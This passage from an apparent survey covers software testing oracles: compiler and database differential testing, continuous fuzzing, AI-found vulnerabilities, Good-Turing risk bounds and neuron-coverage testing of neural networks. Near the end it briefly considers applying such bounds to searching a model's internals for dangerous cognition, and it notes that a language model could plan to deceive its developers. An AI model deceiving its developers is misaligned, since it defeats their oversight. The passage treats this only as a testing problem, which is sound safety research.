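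To confirm a bug, the Csmith team had to persuade a compiler developer, who would rightly ignore a report based on a huge random program. But large programs found the most crashes, and the most effective size averaged 81 KB. Someone therefore had to cut each program down to a few lines that the compiler obviously mistranslated, without introducing undefined behaviour. The bugs did matter to ordinary users. On at least eight occasions, an application developer independently reported a mistranslation that Csmith had also found.

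### Deleting code that never runs

A tester with only one compiler can change the program instead. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should preserve a known relation between the outputs. For example, if the program computes e^x, changing x from 0.3 to −0.3 should give two outputs whose product is 1. Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, calls this "a cute idea" that has no doubt been around for a long time. He was writing about a rival method in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*.

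Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, introduced that method. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I. They may behave quite differently on any other input. A tool called Orion uses this definition to test compilers:

1. Compile a program with optimisation switched off, run it on the chosen inputs, and record the output and the lines that ran.
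2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, choosing them at random.
3. Compile the shortened program at several levels of optimisation and run it on the same inputs. If the output differs from the recorded output, report a bug.

Deleting code that a program never runs on certain inputs cannot change its result on those inputs. But a compiler must produce code that works for every input, so it analyses the shortened program afresh and may optimise it differently.

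One program in GCC's test suite passes several small structures, each made of three one-byte values, to a function that checks ten values and aborts if any is wrong. None is wrong, so the abort commands never run, and Orion could delete five of the ten. This made the function short enough for another compiler, Clang, to copy it into the code that called it. One optimisation then combined the one-byte values into a single four-byte read. A later optimisation treated that read as undefined because it went past the end of a three-byte structure, and left out instructions that should have filled in the structure. A Clang developer called the cause "very, very concerning".

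In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM (the project that includes Clang) that the developers confirmed. Of these, 95 produced wrong code, 33 crashed the compiler and 19 made it hang or run very slowly. Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Csmith. All but four of the team's 195 reports came from Csmith programs that had not revealed a bug until Orion altered them. The original programs were free of undefined behaviour, so the shortened versions were too.

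The team had less success with real software. They saw many inconsistencies but could reduce only one, a crash involving the compression program gzip, to something they could report. *QEMI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to software for quantum computers, where testers also lack a reliable source of right answers.

### Splitting a query into three

Fuzzers had already tested popular database engines heavily and found many crashes. But Rigger and Su (2020) noted in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* that hardly anyone had tackled logic bugs, in which the engine returns the wrong rows without crashing or reporting an error.

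Differential testing is awkward for database engines because they use different dialects of SQL, the database query language. The slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020) quote Cockroach Labs, which makes the engine CockroachDB, on why it could not use another engine, Postgres, as an oracle. Some queries have slightly different meanings in the two engines, and it is tricky to generate queries that should behave identically on both.

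In the paper that accompanies those slides, Rigger and Su test a database engine by comparing its answers to related queries. For any row, a condition in SQL is exactly one of true, false or unknown, and it is unknown when it depends on a missing value, which SQL calls NULL. If the engine fetches the rows for each of these three cases separately, the combined results must equal the result of the same query without the condition.

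Take a table of five employees and the condition "age > 40":

| Name | Age | Correct engine | Faulty engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 | False | False |
| Ben | 51 | True | True |
| Chloe | NULL | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dev | 40 | False | In none of the three results |
| Eva | 62 | True | True |

A query for all employees returns five rows. A correct engine returns Ben and Eva for "age > 40", Ana and Dev for "NOT (age > 40)", and Chloe for "(age > 40) IS NULL", so these three queries also return five rows in total.

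Now suppose that a faulty engine simplifies "NOT (age > 40)" to "age < 40", when it should be "age <= 40". Dev, who is exactly 40, drops out. The three results now contain four rows instead of five, so a script can report a bug without knowing how old Dev is or which result he belongs in. (It has to count duplicates, because two employees with the same name and age should appear twice.)

The slides show a real bug of this sort in MySQL. A query that combined two tables returned a row when it had no condition. When the testers split it into three queries according to whether two columns were equal, all three returned no rows.

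A mismatch shows that at least one result is wrong, but not which one. In one report to MySQL, the original query gave a count of 25, while the counts from its three parts added up to 2,525. Someone has to study the query to find out whether the first count, the second or both are wrong.

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used engines, including SQLite and MySQL. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, and the rest were crashes and unexpected error messages. Koyluoglu also used the method during a summer internship at Microsoft, as she describes in *Mining for logic bugs in the Citus extension to Postgres with SQLancer* (2020). She ran more than 3 million queries in three days, and by the end of the summer the team had opened more than ten bug reports, at least three of them for logic bugs. One involved CROSS JOIN inside a complicated query, a combination the team's manual tests had never included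 because people usually write such joins with a comma.

### Consistent but wrong

Another faulty engine might treat "age > 40" as "age >= 40" everywhere. It would move Dev from the false group to the true group. The three results would still add up to five rows, so the test would pass, even though a query for employees over 40 would return the wrong list. The test would also pass if the engine never read the last row of the table, because Eva would be missing from both sides.

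To catch Dev's misplacement, a tester needs to know something about what the condition means. Rigger and Su's other method, pivoted query synthesis, picks one row and builds a query that has to return it. The tester evaluates the condition only for that row, which is much easier than predicting the whole answer. Rigger and Su found 96 bugs this way.

Adding relations helps, but each still misses some bugs. In *Keep It Simple*, Ba and Rigger (2024) made an engine run the same query using different plans, or sequences of steps, and compared the results. Query partitioning and another established relation could not have found 81% of the logic bugs this revealed, but the new method missed 86% of the bugs the two older relations had found. In *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, Zhang and Rigger (2025) replaced part of a condition with the constant value it should have and checked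 that the answer stayed the same. They found 24 new logic bugs in five engines that others had already tested extensively, and judged that no existing method could have detected 11 of them.

A bug can also survive because nobody has thought of the right relation. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that entered the database engine TiDB in 2019. A query that subtracts a set of rows from itself should return nothing, but TiDB returned 0.3333 when the set was the result of 1 divided by 3. The rule is obvious once stated, yet the bug went unnoticed through years of heavy testing. The overall rate of missed bugs is therefore hard to estimate. According to *SQLaser* (2024), researchers had not extensively studied how completely five such relations, including query partitioning, cover the logic bugs that occur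 in practice.

Before a database engine runs a query, its optimiser turns the query into a plan. If two equivalent queries get the same plan, any error in that plan affects both results, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Systematic Blind Spots in Graph Database Testing*, found that between 5% and 34% of the equivalent pairs they could compare got the same plan. Counting these pairs as passed tests makes the testing look more thorough than it was.

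### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

Different systems can also make the same mistake. This was already a concern in the 1980s, when engineers were interested in N-version programming, in which several programmers independently write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority decides the answer. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. Both proposals depend on the versions rarely failing together.

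Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more. On each test, they compared its 241 true-or-false results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

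Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

In the most striking case, version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Comparing the two versions' results might still have caught some of these failures, because the versions may have got different results wrong. But if both were wrong about the same true-or-false result, they gave the same answer, and a comparison would have missed the error.

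Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

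The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The original paper concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails.

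Yang and colleagues knew of this result and looked for the same effect in compilers, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output from a Csmith program. They think this is because most of the bugs were in optimisations, which work on each compiler's own internal version of the program, and these versions differ a lot. The students' shared mistakes came largely from the geometry and arithmetic of the task, which was the same for everyone. If Yang and colleagues are right, compilers might still share misreadings of the C standard, and Csmith's creators say it is poor at finding failures to follow the standard. Comparing compilers would not reveal an error common to all of them.

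The question has become practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made it so easy to write programs that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program. If a single model writes them all, it would be rash to assume that they fail independently.

### Relations from a language model

Comparisons can also produce far more false alarms than checking for crashes does. Li and colleagues combined eight published methods and ran them for 12 hours on three graph databases, which store items and the connections between them. This produced more than 4,000 reports, most of them false alarms. Some arose because one engine rejected another's dialect, and others came from legitimate differences in meaning. In one case, the graph had a single item with one connection leading back to itself. The same search found one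 match in the engine FalkorDB and none in Neo4j, because FalkorDB allows a match to use a connection twice. Both results are acceptable because the query language leaves this choice open.

Duplicate reports added to the work. In one run, the researchers removed 249 false alarms and found that the remaining 278 reports all came from one bug. They then used language models to help sort the reports, and applied the improved system to NeuG, an engine that earlier studies had not covered. The system found 19 new bugs, all confirmed, and no single method found more than half of them.

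Mang and colleagues used a language model earlier in the process to invent the relations. Their tool, Argus, gives the model a query with gaps and requests a different query that should always return the same rows. Some of the suggestions are wrong, often because they don't handle NULL correctly. Argus therefore passes each pair to SQLSolver, which tries to prove that the two queries are equivalent, and discards any pair without a proof. It then fills the gaps with thousands of pieces of SQL, including features that SQLSolver can't handle by itself.

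Proving each pair of queries equivalent is harder than trying them on a few databases, but two queries can agree on every database tried and still differ on another. Testing could also reject a valid relation if every engine has a bug that breaks it.

Argus found 41 new bugs in five well-tested engines, 36 of them logic bugs. In a six-hour test on one engine, Dolt, its relations exposed 3.33 times as many distinct logic bugs as a combined set of earlier relations. So people no longer have to think of every relation themselves, but they still need a reason to believe each one. SQLSolver can prove them only because SQL has rules that define what a query means.

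Csmith needs a second compiler for the same language, and programs with only one correct result. Orion and query partitioning can work with a single system, but they need a relation that is known to hold. Orion relies on the fact that deleting code that never runs does not change a program's output, and query partitioning on the fact that every SQL condition is true, false or unknown. A consistency test on a neural network's activations would also need a relation, and a reason to expect it to hold for that network.

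## Old bugs in heavily fuzzed code, and what a search that finds nothing shows

Böck's fuzzer took about six hours to find Heartbleed, but he first had to aim it at the right code. Since 2016 Google has run a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that fuzzes open-source software every day. People and AI systems still find serious bugs in some projects that have been in it for years. Usually the fuzzers had never got the program into the state that triggers the bug. Other bugs have no effect that fuzzers are set up to detect. The difference matters when judging how reassuring it is that a long search found nothing.

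### Fuzzing every day

To join OSS-Fuzz, a project's maintainers write fuzz targets, small functions that pass the fuzzer's input to some part of their code. The service compiles the project, runs a coverage-guided fuzzer on each target, and files a report when a run fails. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, counted 1,311 participating projects in September 2025. They report that the service has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since 2016.

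They also analysed 61,444 closed reports. About half of those from C and C++ projects concern mishandled resources, such as accessing memory outside a block, running out of memory or exceeding a time limit. In Python projects, 79% concern control flow, such as a failed assertion. OSS-Fuzz classified 23.48% of all bugs as vulnerabilities. The reports mostly rely on implicit oracles, though maintainers can add their own checks for wrong answers.

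Such reports seldom waste a maintainer's time. Google's announcement *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the service's false-alarm rate near zero. But GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that timeouts are often false alarms, though still worth checking.

In most projects, fuzzing finds bugs quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, usually one a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell to 4.9% by the 26th session and then settled around 2.19%.

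Many of the later finds counted in that last figure are probably new bugs, because the projects keep changing. An earlier study of OSS-Fuzz, which Shirai and colleagues cite, traced 77% of its bugs to recent code changes. The rate at which fuzzers find bugs in later sessions is therefore weak evidence about old bugs that survived the early ones.

### Code that the fuzzers never ran

GStreamer, which plays video and sound on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active fuzz targets, which covered around 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139.

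Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, appeared better tested, with 16 fuzz targets and about 60% coverage. But a document viewer built on Poppler also used a library for DjVu, an older format, and OSS-Fuzz did not include that library in its build. The researcher found a critical vulnerability there. In a third project, Exiv2, researchers usually fuzz the code that reads image data, and bugs survived in the code that writes it.

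In all these cases, fuzzing failed to reach the fault, and the remedy is more fuzz targets. In 2023 Google estimated that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average, and began using language models to write the missing targets. On one small project, coverage rose from 38% to 69%. By late 2024, SC Media reported, the new targets had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects and exposed 26 bugs that Google said the old targets could not have found. Most were over-reads, which a sanitizer detects easily once an input triggers them.

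Fuzzing also missed a bug in the database engine SQLite, partly because the fuzzers tested builds that did not contain it. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google's security researchers built with Google DeepMind, found the bug (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite normally numbers a table's columns from zero upwards, but uses −1 for a special column. One function did not handle the −1 and could write outside its memory. OSS-Fuzz had compiled SQLite without the optional extension that contains this function, and another fuzzing setup used an older version without the bug.

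The Big Sleep team then tried to find the bug by fuzzing. They used a version of SQLite with the extension, checked that the starting files contained the relevant keywords, and ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. An assertion in the test version would have stopped the program if AFL had triggered the bug. But AFL first had to assemble a valid query with the right combination of parts, and the team concluded that coverage was a poor guide to it. They thought a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably do at least as well as their agent, and they did not claim that the agent was better than fuzzing in general.

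Big Sleep's search was also narrow. The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite and told it to look for related problems, reasoning that where there has been one bug there is probably another. The agent started from a vague hypothesis about one part of the code and found a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. The developers fixed the bug before it reached an official release, so it was new even though SQLite is old and heavily fuzzed.

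### The line that ran five million times

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

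*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the tools never triggered the fault, rather than triggering it and failing to recognise it. A common video format divides each frame into slices, which FFmpeg numbers, reserving one number to mean "no slice here". A slice gets the reserved number only in a frame with an enormous number of slices, and real video has only a handful per frame. When a slice does get that number, FFmpeg treats a position outside the picture as part of it, writes outside its memory and crashes.

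AddressSanitizer catches that write. The five million runs probably all had ordinary numbers of slices, so the line worked correctly each time and fuzzing never produced the state in which it fails. Coverage would have helped little, because a frame with tens of thousands of slices runs much the same code as one with hundreds. Neither account gives the basis for Anthropic's figure of five million, but this explanation does not depend on it.

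GitHub gives a smaller, invented example. A function divides by a number that depends on one field of a web request, and the divisor is zero only when that field is exactly 4,312. A fuzzer runs the function 1,910 times and finds nothing. One remedy is to guide the fuzzer by the values a variable has taken as well as by which code has run. But tracking every variable would overwhelm the fuzzer, so someone has to choose which important ones to track.

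Some program states need larger inputs or longer runs than a fuzzer normally permits. One bug in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, needs an input of more than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte. A bug in Poppler appears only after a counter has gone up about four billion times. Demonstrating it took 12 hours, while fuzzers typically allow each run a few milliseconds.

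Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Two mistakes that are harmless in normal use can together crash the machine, but only if an incoming number is far outside the range that real traffic uses. A fuzzer that triggered the bug could hardly have missed it, because the whole operating system crashes. The bug is still weaker evidence about fuzzing than the FFmpeg flaw, because it is unclear how heavily anyone had fuzzed this code.

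The model searches differently from AFL. Carlini and colleagues ask it to rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. They then start many copies, each on a different file, and tell them little more than to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, looks for possible bugs and runs the program to check them. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

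AddressSanitizer, the oracle that fuzzers also use for memory errors, confirmed each of these findings, so the researchers had met no false alarms among them. They also tried the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. It produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Since the test scored crashes, a fuzzer would presumably have recognised most of these failures if it had produced the right inputs, so the hard part was reaching the faults.

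### Flaws that do not crash anything

AI systems also find flaws that a crash-based oracle would miss. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the flaws it has reported. Most of the named entries are memory errors, but several in wolfSSL, an encryption library, are not. One wolfSSL function decrypted messages without checking the tag, a short code used to detect whether anyone has altered the message.

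A fuzzer could easily have triggered this fault by changing one byte of an encrypted message and passing the result to the function. The function would have returned the altered text and ended normally, so AddressSanitizer would have had nothing to report and the fuzz target would have recorded every such run as a success. To catch the fault, a tester has to add the rule that the function must reject an altered message. That rule is easy to state and works for any message, much like the relations that expose wrong answers in databases.

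Without such a rule, a person usually has to judge whether a finding is valid. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found, and judged 94.2% of them valid. That rate is good, but it may be lower among the remaining candidates, because the company gives priority to the most serious ones. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. Kilian and Ingram complain that scanners relying only on AI agents often produce many false alarms, and give this as one reason to keep fuzzing.

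### Estimating what remains

Before anyone found the FFmpeg flaw, fuzzers had run the program a great many times without exposing it. Marcel Böhme, a software testing researcher, borrowed a way to interpret such results from ecology. An ecologist who has caught a thousand moths may want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the collection. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", treats each run of a program as a catch. A species is any kind of event that the tester chooses to distinguish, such as a particular crash or path through the code.

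The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, needs only two numbers. If f1 kinds of event appeared exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about

f1 / n.

This is because only the f1 runs that produced one-offs showed a kind of event that none of the other runs did. So a fraction f1/n of the runs showed something new compared with all the rest, and the next run should do so about as often.

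Suppose a fuzzer runs an image viewer 100,000 times and the tester sorts the runs by the path they took through the code. The runs took 400 different paths, 12 of them exactly once. The chance that the next run takes a new path is about 12/100,000, or roughly one in 8,300. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no run has failed so far, this is also an upper estimate of the chance that the next run fails, because a failure would itself be something new.

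A simpler bound applies to a single event, such as "any crash", that has never happened in n independent runs. If its chance in each run is p, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 runs without a crash, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a crash is below 3/100,000, or 0.00003, per run.

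This bound is tighter than 0.00012 because it covers only crashes, while the Good-Turing figure covers every new path. The bound no longer applies once a crash has occurred, but Good-Turing can still estimate the chance of a new kind of crash by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once.

### The cost of one more bug

More computers don't easily make up for a low chance per run. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran AFL and another popular fuzzer, libFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in about half the time, but finding additional bugs is much harder because each new vulnerability takes exponentially more time than the last. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get but new ones become steadily rarer.

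A program might have four bugs that appear on average once in a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million runs. Each takes about ten times as long to find as the one before. Doubling the machines halves the wait for each bug, but finding the fourth as quickly as the third takes ten times as many machines. Real bugs are less evenly spaced, but the pattern is similar.

The pattern applies to a fuzzer that keeps working in the same way. Google Project Zero suggested that AFL, which had found SQLite bugs easily in 2015, had reached a "natural saturation point" after years of use. Big Sleep still found a bug in SQLite by reading the code, and OSS-Fuzz found 26 bugs when Google gave it new targets. A search that stops finding bugs may have reached the limit of its method while bugs remain.

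### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates assume that every run is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so the chance of each kind of event never changes. The Wisconsin team's random streams came close to this, but AFL is designed to work differently. It keeps useful inputs and alters them, which can make events likely that were almost impossible before. In Böck's experiment, the chance of finding Heartbleed presumably jumped once AFL had turned a handshake message into a heartbeat, so an estimate made just before that would have been far too low. Shirai and colleagues report that Böhme and others later found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, and proposed a more realistic method.

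Even a correct estimate applies only to the inputs that the fuzzer tends to produce. If we treat the five million runs of the FFmpeg line as independent draws, the 3/n bound puts the chance of triggering the flaw below about one in 1.7 million per run. That may well be right for those tools, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who builds the necessary file on purpose, or to a model that works out from the code what the file must contain.

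The estimates also count only the failures that the oracle registers. Suppose that in 2013 a tester watching only for crashes had sent a million altered heartbeat messages to a vulnerable server, and one in a hundred had made it leak memory but none had crashed it. The tester would have counted no failures and concluded, with 95% confidence, that fewer than three messages in a million cause a failure. The true rate would have been 10,000 in a million, over 3,000 times that bound. More runs would have lowered the bound and made the tester more confident. With AddressSanitizer as the oracle, the same messages would probably have shown that the server was unsafe.

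For these estimates to apply to a search of a model's internals, a researcher would have to keep the model unchanged and draw each trial independently from a fixed distribution of inputs such as prompts, layers and disturbances. The result would hold only for that distribution, so a bound based on random disturbances might not cover a state that an unusual prompt produces in ordinary use. Good-Turing would also require a rule for when two strange results count as the same kind, which is harder to decide for two odd paragraphs of text than for two crashes. The researcher would also need to know s, the share of dangerous cognition cases that the oracle detects. If the oracle raises no false alarms, the 3/n bound becomes 3/(s × n). After 100,000 trials with no finding, the bound is 0.00003 if the oracle detects every case and 0.0003 if it detects one in ten, but there is no bound if it detects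 none. Researchers can measure s for behaviours they have planted in a model, but they would have to assume that it is similar for dangers they have not thought of.

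## Neuron coverage: fuzzing applied to neural networks

AFL chooses which inputs to keep based on which code they run, but code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network's behaviour. An image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a lorry, and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including image classifiers, self-driving systems and malware detectors, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every case. Coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks therefore needed a different measure of coverage.

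### Counting neurons instead of branches

Pei and colleagues counted neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single number, its output. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one input in the test set. Neuron coverage is then

(neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input) / (all neurons).

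(The formula printed in the paper says "for all" inputs, but the experiments use "at least one".)

Take a layer of four neurons and three inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A covers neuron 1, B adds neuron 4 and C adds nothing, so coverage is 2 of 4 neurons, or 50%. With a threshold of 0, neuron 2 is also covered and coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, only neuron 1 is covered and coverage is 25%.

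The threshold matters even more in real networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured neuron coverage in eight of them on ordinary test images. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75, so a coverage figure means very little without its threshold.

Input C activates neuron 4 without neuron 1, which neither A nor B does, but the measure does not count this new combination.

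### DeepXplore: searching for disagreement

Pei and colleagues wanted inputs that activate new neurons and that a network gets wrong. Their oracle was differential testing, with three networks for the same task in place of Csmith's compilers. The search goes like this:

1. Take an image that all three networks classify in the same way, for example as a car.
2. Pick one of the networks at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
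3. Calculate a score: the other networks' confidence that the image is a car, minus λ₁ times the chosen network's confidence, plus λ₂ times the neuron's output. The two λs are weights that the tester sets.
4. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the score, while obeying rules such as "only make it lighter or darker".
5. Repeat until the networks disagree, then save the image.

Step 4 is much more efficient than AFL's trial and error. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so calculus gives the direction to change each pixel.

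DeepXplore started with 2,000 inputs per network and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each. In one, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Nobody had listed that bend as a danger, although the team had chosen lighting as one of the properties to vary.

The oracle misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes were unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason to doubt this, and so is the fact that the three networks for each task were trained on the same dataset.

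False alarms are also a problem. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many of the images generated by DeepXplore and a later tool, DeepTest, were driving scenes turned completely white. If two networks disagree about how to steer on a blank image, neither is wrong in any useful sense. Undefined behaviour in C causes the same problem when testers compare compilers.

Pei and colleagues also planted a fault by relabelling 30% of the 9s in a collection of handwritten digits as 1s. They trained one network on the altered data and another on the clean data, then searched for images that the first classified as 1 and the second as 9. By looking for training images that resembled these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The result is impressive, but they already knew which two digits to compare.

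It is less clear how much neuron coverage contributed to these results. In three experiments on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the search with and without the coverage term. Including it raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argued that the images were more diverse, and that a few disagreements with different causes are worth more than many with the same cause. That argument is reasonable, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from those in the starting image, which doesn't show that the disagreements had different causes.

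### TensorFuzz: keeping inputs that look new

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) built *TensorFuzz*, a fuzzer closer to AFL. They thought neuron coverage was too easy to complete, citing an earlier result in which 25 random images activated nearly every neuron in a digit classifier. TensorFuzz instead records the activations of one or more layers as a list of numbers and finds the most similar earlier list. If the distance between the two exceeds a chosen limit, the fuzzer treats the input as new and keeps it to mutate further.

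In the four-neuron example, the distance between A and B is the square root of 0.2² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.3², or about 0.37. C is about 0.73 from B and 0.94 from A. With a distance limit of 0.5, TensorFuzz would discard B and keep C, whereas neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 increases with B but not with C.

Odena and Goodfellow tried three ways of recognising a fault, which happen to match the three kinds of automatic oracle.

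Their implicit oracle was "not a number", the value that computer arithmetic produces for operations such as zero divided by zero. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation in it and checked that no image in the dataset triggered the error. In all ten runs, the fuzzer found an input that triggered it. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

Their derived oracle compared a network with a compressed copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for about 70% of the images the fuzzer started from, it found a nearby image on which they disagreed. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of attempts. This comparison is easier to interpret than DeepXplore's because the copy is supposed to match the original.

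The specified oracle was a list of ten words that a small language model trained on Shakespeare was forbidden to produce. In 24 hours, the fuzzer found inputs that made the model produce six of the words, and random search found inputs for one.

These experiments are good evidence that some form of coverage can guide a search of a network, but they were small, and the numerical error was deliberate. A later version of *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) partly answers this objection, because it found broken loss functions in popular software on GitHub. (A loss function scores a network's errors during training.) Those were mistakes in human-written code, much like the bugs that ordinary fuzzers find. A "not a number" value is probably the closest thing a network has to a crash, but a language model could plan to deceive its developers without any arithmetic error.

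### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Other researchers tried to make neuron coverage harder to satisfy. *k-multisection coverage*, one of several measures defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If neuron 1 in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the three inputs reach three of its four sections. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs above or below the training range. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, took account of how important different parts of the network are. By 2022, Usman, Sun and colleagues had published a tool that calculates six coverage measures, in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*.

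Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage, as originally defined, improves a test set. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, and added to each a term that rewards more even activity across a layer. This term tends to raise neuron coverage. By varying its strength and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then compared coverage with the share of images the network got wrong, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes.

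If neuron coverage were a good target, errors found, naturalness and the evenness of the spread of answers should all rise with it. Each was compared with coverage in 64 results, for different networks, methods and thresholds. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with errors found in only 2 results, with naturalness in 1 and with an even spread of answers in 3. Negative correlations were much more common, with 33, 44 and 21 respectively.

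One experiment with handwritten digits suggests a reason. Images of 8s activated more neurons than images of other digits. When the team altered 30 images of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Apparently, the easiest way to activate more neurons was to make every image look a bit like an 8.

These results are somewhat weaker evidence against neuron coverage than they appear. The study called a correlation "strong" only if it was at least 0.7, which is a high threshold. A search with two goals also often does worse at each, and the share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the team gave coverage more weight. So the experiment shows that maximising neuron coverage is a bad idea, but not that a naturally varied set of tests with high coverage is worse than one with low coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do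 not claim the measure is useless, and they point out that in ordinary software, code coverage does not correlate strongly with how well a set of tests finds bugs.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) used a coverage-guided fuzzer to generate images and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the networks did not improve as coverage rose, and the fuzzer was less effective than a standard method for making adversarial examples. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage probably came from the accompanying search for adversarial examples. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since its score rewards disagreement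 directly and it found more disagreements with the coverage term switched off.

### Coverage in language models

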